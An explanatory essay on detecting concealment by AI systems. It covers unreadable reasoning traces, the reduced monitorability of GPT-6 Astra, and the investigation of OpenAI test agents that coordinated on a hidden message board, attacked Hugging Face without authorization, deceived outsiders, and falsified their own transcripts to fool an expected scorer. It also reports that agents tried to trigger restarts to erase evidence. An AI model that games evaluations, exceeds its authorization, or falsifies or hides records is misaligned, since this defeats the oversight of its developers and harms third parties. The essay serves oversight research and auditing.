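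The auditors would need only a sample. If a share *f* of all the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 25% of items would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Nobody has yet tried this method at an AI company, and auditors might be lenient if they depend on the company they audit for income.

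A failed audit shows that nobody understood the work, which can happen without concealment. A good explanation doesn't prove honesty either, especially in an AI-run unit, where a model can write a fluent summary of anything in seconds. The owner of the five hundred shops should therefore choose the decisions to audit at random, have someone outside the shop trace a few claims in each summary back to the archive, and check whether the errors cluster around forbidden purchases.

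## AI reasoning that people cannot read

An owner who doubts a shop's fluent summaries could read the AI's reasoning traces instead. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. AI companies read these traces, or have other models read them, to catch misconduct. Most traces are in plain language, but some turn into gibberish. While working on a chemistry problem, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where "benz Sibelius" apparently meant benzyne, a short-lived chemical. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about such traces, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's model o3.

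Ordinary training can garble a model's reasoning trace even if neither the developer nor the model has any reason to hide it. A garbled trace may therefore have an innocent explanation, although an employee who kept similar notes would look secretive.

### How training on answers affects the trace

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes everything in the successful attempts slightly more likely. In the simplest version, nothing grades the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

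Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets four right. By chance, the stray word "vantage" turns up in three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones. If each right attempt counts +½ and each wrong one −½, the word's total is 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = +1, so the model will use it a little more often. On another problem the total might be −1. These chance effects should mostly cancel out, but if they don't, nothing in the grading pushes the model back towards English. A stray word that often follows good reasoning will also become more common as that reasoning does.

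The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that researchers rewarded for following a hidden rule about loan applications, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned the rule but filled its reasoning traces with irrelevant reasons. When a researcher made it answer without a trace, it still followed the rule 74% or 81% of the time, depending on the prompt, down from 99.5% with one. The essay concludes that the trace was largely a leftover from training, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would be right half the time, the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing, so the trace may still have helped the model follow the rule.

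### Six possible causes

Leftovers are only one possible reason for strange language. The table lists six, with the evidence each would lead an investigator to expect.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A better private language | The model gives words new meanings that let it think more efficiently | Odd traces produce more right answers than plain ones on the same question |
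| Useless by-products | Training rewards accidents that happened alongside good reasoning | Cutting the odd text makes no difference |
| Context refresh | Filler puts distance between the model and a failed approach, so it can try another | Odd text follows repeated failure, and any other filler works as well |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model writes obscurely because people read its traces | Odd text clusters around things readers would object to |
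| Natural drift | Words change for no benefit, like the language of an isolated island | Separate training runs drift in different directions |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures start at once and garble each other | Odd text appears on problems that call for both |

Several causes can act together. A stray word might begin as an accident, spread, and later become useful as filler.

Deliberate obfuscation is the only one of the six explanations that requires a reader to hide things from. An efficient private language would be as innocent as the shorthand two agents use to save time. Obfuscation also seems the least likely of the six when training ignores the content of the trace, because the model then gets no reward for hiding anything.

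### A test of 14 models

In October 2025 a researcher published a test of 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The test scored how hard each stretch of about 5,000 characters was to read. Ten of the models were reasoning models, and six of those were versions of Claude, whose reasoning traces stayed readable. The other four (DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3) all produced some unreadable traces, though they always wrote the answer in clear language.

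Training seems to cause the unreadable text, because DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote any. A model's size made little difference. Reasoning traces usually began clearly and became harder to read as they went on.

The researcher next tested whether QwQ needed the unreadable text, by cutting off its traces where they became hard to read and making it answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53% according to the paper's abstract, while wrong answers increased by 36% according to the researcher's online summary. The figures agree if the first is a relative fall and the second is in percentage points. Accuracy would then have dropped 36 points, from about 68% to 32%. If both were relative changes, accuracy would have ended at about 19%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

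This result suggests that something after the cut was useful. It doesn't show that the gibberish helped, because the cut also removed any readable reasoning that followed. A better test would replace only the gibberish with filler of the same length. If accuracy did not fall, the gibberish's meaning could not have mattered, though its presence might have.

Traces were also less readable on harder questions, even after the researcher accounted for those traces being longer. Most of the six causes could explain this. A hard problem gives a model more use for an efficient language, more failed approaches to get away from, and more chances for its habits to conflict.

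The last experiment is a better test of whether the odd text is a private language. The researcher had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared how often its readable and unreadable attempts were right. The average correlation was 0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. If the odd text were a better language for reasoning, the attempts that used it should have succeeded more often. It could still have helped if QwQ mostly used it when it was already struggling, because the benefit of the text and the difficulty of the problem would then cancel out.

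The researcher therefore doubted that the gibberish was a code carrying hidden meaning. Such a code would need more consistency than these models had shown, and Claude performed very well without one. The researcher thought the odd words were more likely leftovers that now help trigger the next step. But the model did worse without the text, so the experiments could not rule out a code. Even if most of the odd words are useless, a monitor can't tell which ones matter.

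For someone investigating concealment, the most useful part of the test may be its use of chemistry questions, which give a model nothing obvious to hide. The traces therefore provide a baseline for how often a model's reasoning is unreadable when it is probably not concealing anything, and that baseline is above zero for four of the ten reasoning models. An owner who finds gibberish in the traces of an AI-run shop should first check how often the same model writes it while doing harmless work.

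### Producing gibberish on purpose

Another group of researchers tried to create unreadable reasoning by changing how they trained two small models on mathematics problems. If training pressure easily produces a private language, some of these changes should have led to one.

| Change in training | What happened to the traces | Did the odd text do any work? |
|---|---|---|
| More randomness in choosing words | Stray words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared among sound calculations | Apparently not, since the calculations were complete without them |
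| A limit on length | Traces got shorter, and under tight limits the model guessed | No working shorthand appeared |
| A reward for differing from the original model | The model solved the problem and then added long runs of punctuation or other junk | No |

These results suggest that the strange words are more likely to be useless by-products than a private language. When the researchers asked the models what the words meant, the models could not explain them. The same words also appeared in separate training runs, which is evidence against purely random drift and suggests that the original model already tended to use them.

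The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and many of the problems were school arithmetic. The researchers think a model might learn to use its nonsense words if it were trained for longer. Removing them would then reduce accuracy, as the cut did with QwQ.

### Whether a trace is reasoning at all

Being able to read a model's reasoning trace matters most to an owner if the trace shows how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks it often doesn't. In a 2026 position paper, his group urged researchers to stop treating traces as reasoning or thinking.

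Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes some of the evidence. Kambhampati's group found in 2025 that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model that had learned only from correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before giving a right answer. Researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could replace a written trace. In another study of openly available models, between 30% and 60% of the steps in a trace had very little effect on the answer.

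Kambhampati compares the trace to mumbling while trying to remember something. The words help the model retrieve a suitable answer but need not describe how it does so. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying the company's model reasons as a person would. He also dismisses some of the critical research as the product of a quirk in older models. He may be right that some findings don't carry over, because nearly all researchers outside the large companies have to work with smaller, open models.

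An owner can use traces for monitoring without settling this dispute, because a trace can describe a calculation poorly and still reveal what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues had a monitor model read another model's trace and answer questions about what that model did. For example, they might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. Monitors that could read traces did much better than those that saw only a model's actions.

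If Kambhampati is right, gibberish in a reasoning trace is less suspicious than it seems, because even a clear trace may contain many words that don't help the model reach its answer. Readers would also have less reason to trust a clear trace, since the model could have reached its answer some other way.

### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

More recent evidence suggests that a trace can become less useful even when its language stays clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's trace is less likely to contain incriminating information.

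OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when the testers compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, while the reason given in the trace seemed unrelated to that change.

A more capable model may need fewer notes. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, compares such a model to a well-prepared student who uses less scrap paper in an exam. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, writes about 80% more text than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody treats Sol's brevity as a warning sign. This explains short traces well, but it doesn't explain the misleading reasons.

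Astra can also control what it writes in its trace much better than earlier models could. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. But the question only required a fact, so Astra may not have needed to write out any reasoning.

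These results weaken the case for relying on traces. Less than a year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why monitoring worked: models had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they were bad at keeping information out of the trace even when told to. Astra is much better at leaving information out, and it can do far more without a trace. According to tests by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, the length of task Astra can manage without one may have grown about tenfold.

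Part of the first reason still holds. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, so a task that requires a written trace should still leave some evidence in that trace. OpenAI also stresses that most of its worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

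In an evaluation of monitor evasion, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning trace could make the trace disproportionately short. This fits concealment better than efficiency, since a model that wrote less only because it needed fewer notes would have no reason to shorten its trace when told about a monitor. This was a single evaluation in an artificial setting, so it shows what Astra can do under pressure but is weak evidence about its everyday work.

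Outsiders have trouble checking any of this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the trace behind a famous proof, but OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra and could see its traces on two of those days. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model, partly because Astra so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

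### Reasoning between the words

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. The report led critics to suspect that Astra did some of its reasoning outside its trace.

An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers, writes a token, and starts again. A looped model runs some layers more than once before writing each token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs 22 blocks of layers twice. It does as much calculation per token as a model with 44 blocks while storing only 22, and the second pass produces no text of its own.

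Every language model does some unwritten calculation of this kind, so what matters is how much Astra does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of calculation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the longest calculation Astra can do between one token and the next is at most about twice as long as in a model from 2023. Reasoning that needs many more steps would still have to pass through text. Raschka explains that a looped model can still write a trace, so Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, overstates the problem by writing that such a model's only readable output is its final answer.

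Soon after the release, Raschka wrote that OpenAI had highly likely used looping, though the company had not officially confirmed it. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which nearly confirms that it was used. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace, and Raschka also doubts that looping made the traces less informative. Nobody outside the company can test either claim without access to the model.

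Several of the critics worried less about Astra than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Those companies could make their AI much harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to hiding misconduct. Looping can reduce the cost of running a model, and reasoning that never becomes text is harder for competitors to copy. Kahn cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, while a September 2026 study that Raschka describes estimated savings of only about 7% to 18% in training.

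### When correction favours what nobody can read

Problems can also end up hidden in a reasoning trace without anyone planning it. Reviewers correct the problems they can see, so those in passages they can't read are more likely to remain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model running a shop has 100 bad habits, such as buying from a banned supplier. Its reasoning traces show 90 of them plainly and the other ten in garbled form, for reasons that have nothing to do with the owner. Each month the owner has the model retrained, which removes half of the remaining plain habits but only a tenth of the remaining garbled ones. After six months, about one plain habit and five garbled ones are left. The garbled share has risen from 10% to nearly 80%, although no trace has become harder to read and nobody has tried to hide anything.

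*Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares training to evolution, which keeps traits that happened to accompany success whether or not they caused it. In the invented shop, the garbled habits last because garbling protects them from correction. This counts as concealment, as do the omissions of bad news that graders can train into a model. But the pattern doesn't show a motive, because it would appear even if the model didn't know that anyone read its traces.

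Penalizing a model for the reasoning in its trace is even riskier, because it can teach the model to hide that reasoning. The owner is therefore better off looking for bad purchases in bank and stock records, which don't depend on what the model writes.

The owner can also use those records to check whether the gibberish is innocent. Suppose 10% of the traces behind permitted purchases are unreadable. If about 10% of the traces behind forbidden purchases are also unreadable, the gibberish is probably a harmless by-product. If 60% are, unreadable traces are six times as common where there is something to hide, which could result from either deliberate obfuscation or months of selective correction. To tell which, the owner could run the original model, from before the corrections began, on the same work. If the corrections created the gap, it should not appear in the original model's traces,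 unless the developer's own training had already introduced it. If the model was garbling its traces on purpose, the original would probably do so too.

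## The OpenAI agents' message board: an investigation of concealment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers search the agents' records, including their reasoning traces. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), answers seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI. The fifth was whether the agents took active steps to conceal their actions.

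### How the agents came to work together

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other route. But the designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified weakness provides no usable way in.

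Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible exercise found it could leave messages on an internal system the other agents also used, and asked them for ideas. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records, see that they had cheated, and fail them, so they spent much of their joint effort on ways to fool it. On July 11, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

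OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared. They could have passed simply by submitting the flags.

The group resembled an organization in several ways. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents took ownership of shared tools, vetoed one another's plans and passed on notes when their runs were ending. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the others.

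The likeness also fails in other ways. Nobody founded the group, gave it a purpose or was responsible for it. Authority was weak. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single unreleased research model (the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol), so their agreement counted for less than agreement among 700 people would. The group was more like an unauthorized club of employees inside a firm, with OpenAI as the principal.

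### The first innocent account

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI had already said that the agents were acting without malice and only trying to solve the evaluation.

The traces show that agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its exercise was impossible and its peers were taking part. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

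OpenAI's description of the agents' goal is better supported. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, so they were trying to pass. But none of this shows whether the agents hid what they were doing, because an agent can knowingly break the rules without hiding it.

### Records too long to read

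The board held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. At ten seconds a message, one person could read all the messages in 175 hours, a little over four working weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 97 years to read them all.

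Agents that run for days normally produce long transcripts, which can make their activity hard to follow even if they aren't concealing anything. The length may also help explain how OpenAI overlooked a message board on its own system, even though it was written mostly in recognizable English. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible.

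OpenAI itself had also destroyed some of the evidence. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June, and on July 4 their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, and on July 6 it replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. The repair is a good innocent explanation for the loss, and unlike Arthur Andersen's shredding, it happened before any outsider began asking questions.

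### A notation shaped by the channel

The board's first message read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An agent named after its exercise was asking for ideas because nothing in the practice program used the faulty code's output. The message looks like a cipher to an outsider mostly because of the channel. Nobody had designed the system for conversation, and it accepted only short labels, so agents joined words with underscores and left out whatever they could. They began messages with "zz" to put them at the top of the usual tool's reverse alphabetical list, where an agent trying to hide its messages would not have wanted them.

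The agents often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. People had more trouble. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, nineteen of them had signed 429 messages. A signature makes the record more trustworthy because it shows who wrote each message, and it leaves the text readable.

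Encryption would be more suspicious, because a shortage of space can't explain it. The investigators decoded roughly 4,500 files, and 28 were of an encrypted type. But the agents might have copied files that someone else had encrypted, or been protecting files from one another, so the format alone doesn't show that they were hiding anything from OpenAI.

### Gaps in the transcripts

To estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Their first set of about 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, in which the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author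 of six more. An owner can run the same check on any unit that hands over its files, by picking items at random from one record and looking for the matching entries in another.

The larger set of transcripts still had gaps. Technical restarts, an ordinary fault, had erased recent entries from many of them, losing an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents tried to cause a restart because it could remove the evidence that they had seen a flag improperly. The investigators saw no sign that any of them succeeded, but a successful attempt might have erased its own evidence and left a gap that looked the same as one from an ordinary restart.

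### What OpenAI kept secret

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, though the private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed figures such as the agents' budgets, and some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

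Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for most of this, since competitors could learn from a model's raw reasoning. The redactions also matter less because OpenAI allowed something close to a confidential inspection, giving the investigators access to over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted.

As a safeguard, the investigators included a statement on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had arranged for this statement to indicate whether OpenAI had cut something important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. Readers could then have learned that there was a serious disagreement without learning what had been cut. The omission about training is the hardest to dismiss, because it may bear on why the model behaved as it did.

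### The search for concealment

No team could read 1,300 such transcripts in a few days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search them. For each kind of behaviour, the model went through every transcript in pieces, listed the passages that seemed to show that behaviour, and rated them from 1 to 5. An AI agent then reviewed the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote its conclusions. The researchers also read selected passages themselves. They ran twelve of these searches on the full set, and the table gives the results most relevant to concealment.

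| What the investigators looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Evading automated security checks | Frequent, usually to get past an immediate obstacle |
| Deceiving people | Rare and mostly weak examples |
| Falsifying the record of commands as they ran | Clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% |
| Changing earlier entries in the real transcript | Many attempts, but no success found |
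| Disguising their own reasoning to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Warning a person about the misconduct | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

A falsified transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one.

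The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed several cases that the researchers later noticed, and a skilful falsification would look like an ordinary entry. The researchers doubt that there were many skilful falsifications, because they found only crude tests and would have expected some attempts of middling quality too. Interest in tampering was much more common than success. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest, and looser criteria gave estimates of about half.

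Few of the examples of agents deceiving people involved deceiving OpenAI. In the clearest ones, the agents deceived Hugging Face or others whose systems or data they wanted to reach. One agent submitted harmful code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another chose a stolen account because it looked established, so a data owner would be more likely to approve a request from it.

The agents' failure to warn anyone is ambiguous. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had no way to reach a person. The second group resembles the parties in Dye's model whose silence is innocent because they have nothing they can disclose. But these agents found ingenious ways to reach one another and did not look for a way to reach OpenAI. When one agent saw an exposed private key, it called for urgent containment on the message board instead. An agent's silence would be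 much more informative if developers gave every agent an obvious way to report misconduct.

### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

The agents wrote down their purposes as they worked, whereas investigators at Enron and the Post Office had to infer people's purposes from meeting notes and memos. One agent proposed creating a "sanitized fake trajectory", a false record of its actions, hoping the scorer would read it instead of the real one. A fault in the logging software could explain a wrong entry, but not a written plan to make one.

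These traces are better evidence than most statements of motive, because the agents seem to have worried little that the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest the reason may be OpenAI's efforts to avoid training its models on their reasoning. An Enron manager writing a memo had more reason to think about who might read it later.

The traces are less reliable as evidence that a motive was absent than that one was present, because even a clear trace can leave out part of how a model reached its decision. The evidence is therefore strong that many agents meant to fool the scorer, but only moderate that few of them cared about fooling people.

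### Whether it matters that the target was a scorer

In every case the investigators saw, agents who wrote about falsifying their transcripts aimed to trick the automated scorer. This sounds like cheating on an exam, which is less alarming than a plot against OpenAI.

The difference is smaller than it seems for a principal who relies on the same records. The agents falsified the transcripts that people later used to investigate them. A principal also relies partly on the scorer to learn whether an agent did its work properly. Volkswagen's software responded to the conditions of a laboratory test and contained no representation of a regulator, but it still deceived the regulators who relied on the result.

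The falsification also meets the working test for concealment, which is whether the opacity would exist if nobody were looking. The scorer's check did not exist, so nobody was looking, but the agents expected it to, and their expectation is what matters for the test. It was a reasonable expectation, since they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and had been warned in their instructions that they would fail for using other routes.

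The intended target matters more for predicting what agents will do next. An agent that only wants to pass has no reason to falsify records in unscored work, and it might answer a direct question honestly. An agent that wants to keep people ignorant would have reason to falsify those records too, and to disguise its reasoning. The agents left their reasoning visible, which fits an agent that only wants to pass much better.

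OpenAI could test this by repeating the exercises and telling half the agents that only the flag would count. If the falsification stopped in that half, the scorer was the reason. The investigators could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Even if the agents falsified records only because of the scorer, people are still at risk. The agents shared their tools for falsifying records with the whole board, and an agent with a different motive could use them to mislead a person. The best protection is a second record that the agents cannot reach. When one agent tested a falsified command, the file that the recorded command should have created did not exist. In an AI-run shop, bank and stock records could expose the same kind of mismatch between what the agents recorded and what happened.

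### AI tools as investigators

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have AI do the reading. That is roughly $300 per transcript, and nearly six times what the university received for the study that exposed Volkswagen's emissions. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could read in about ten minutes what was assumed to take a person 97 years.

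The analysis agents' reading was not very dependable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers often found hard to understand and could only partly check.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When it summarized the case of the harmful code labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The researchers never caught it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed.

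This bias has little effect on the 96 cases, because a person can confirm a false entry by reading the transcript. It matters much more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, since a model biased in the agents' favor would overlook borderline cases.

An owner in the same position could have another developer's model reread a sample. The owner could also plant known examples of concealment in the transcripts and count how many the model reading them finds. If it found 40 of 50 planted cases, a count of 96 real cases would suggest a true total of about 120, assuming the real ones were no harder to spot.

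More time on site changed the answer to the fifth question. The investigators originally planned for two days, but they found the falsified records only on their third visit, after their first search for deception had missed them. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published without their strongest evidence of concealment.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

A METR proposal, which The Decoder summarized in July, had described what a proper investigation would need. The table compares those requirements with what the investigators got.

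| METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

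Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI had chosen the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The company could also cut material from the published text. METR had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it would want access to future incidents. Some critics concluded that the investigation should not be called independent.

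The agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems after July 13, when the period under investigation ended. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt to change old records in the days they studied, but they could not rule out that some agents succeeded later, when greater access probably gave them better opportunities.

METR had worked under publication restrictions before. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an earlier model under a nondisclosure agreement that let the company approve the published text.

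The investigators say that OpenAI was very forthcoming. It invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and say this affected their judgment when drafting and editing. They still stand by their conclusions.

The pressure this admission describes would more likely soften the report's wording or emphasis than change a count of transcripts. The investigation also compares well with Enron's first inquiry, in which the lawyers agreed not to examine the deals in detail. Wijk and colleagues worked from the underlying records and published a long account of what they could not check.

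### How alarmed to be

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It runs 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. The company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On this view, stronger barriers would not have been enough, because the models were also pursuing something their developer did not want. Critics complained that OpenAI quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, which leaves the outside investigation as the main public evidence of what the agents intended.

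Cotra, writing for herself, drew a more alarming conclusion. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She also thought these agents were hardly trying to be stealthy, and that later ones could cover their tracks better if they cared about human investigators.

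The incident supports part of her forecast by showing that agents can organize on a large scale and falsify the records people use to check on them. But the forecast also requires agents to want to hide from people over a long period, and the investigators found little sign of that. Many of the agents had impossible exercises, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. Still, The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. Running the same models on exercises they could complete honestly would show how often they falsify records when they have less reason to cheat.
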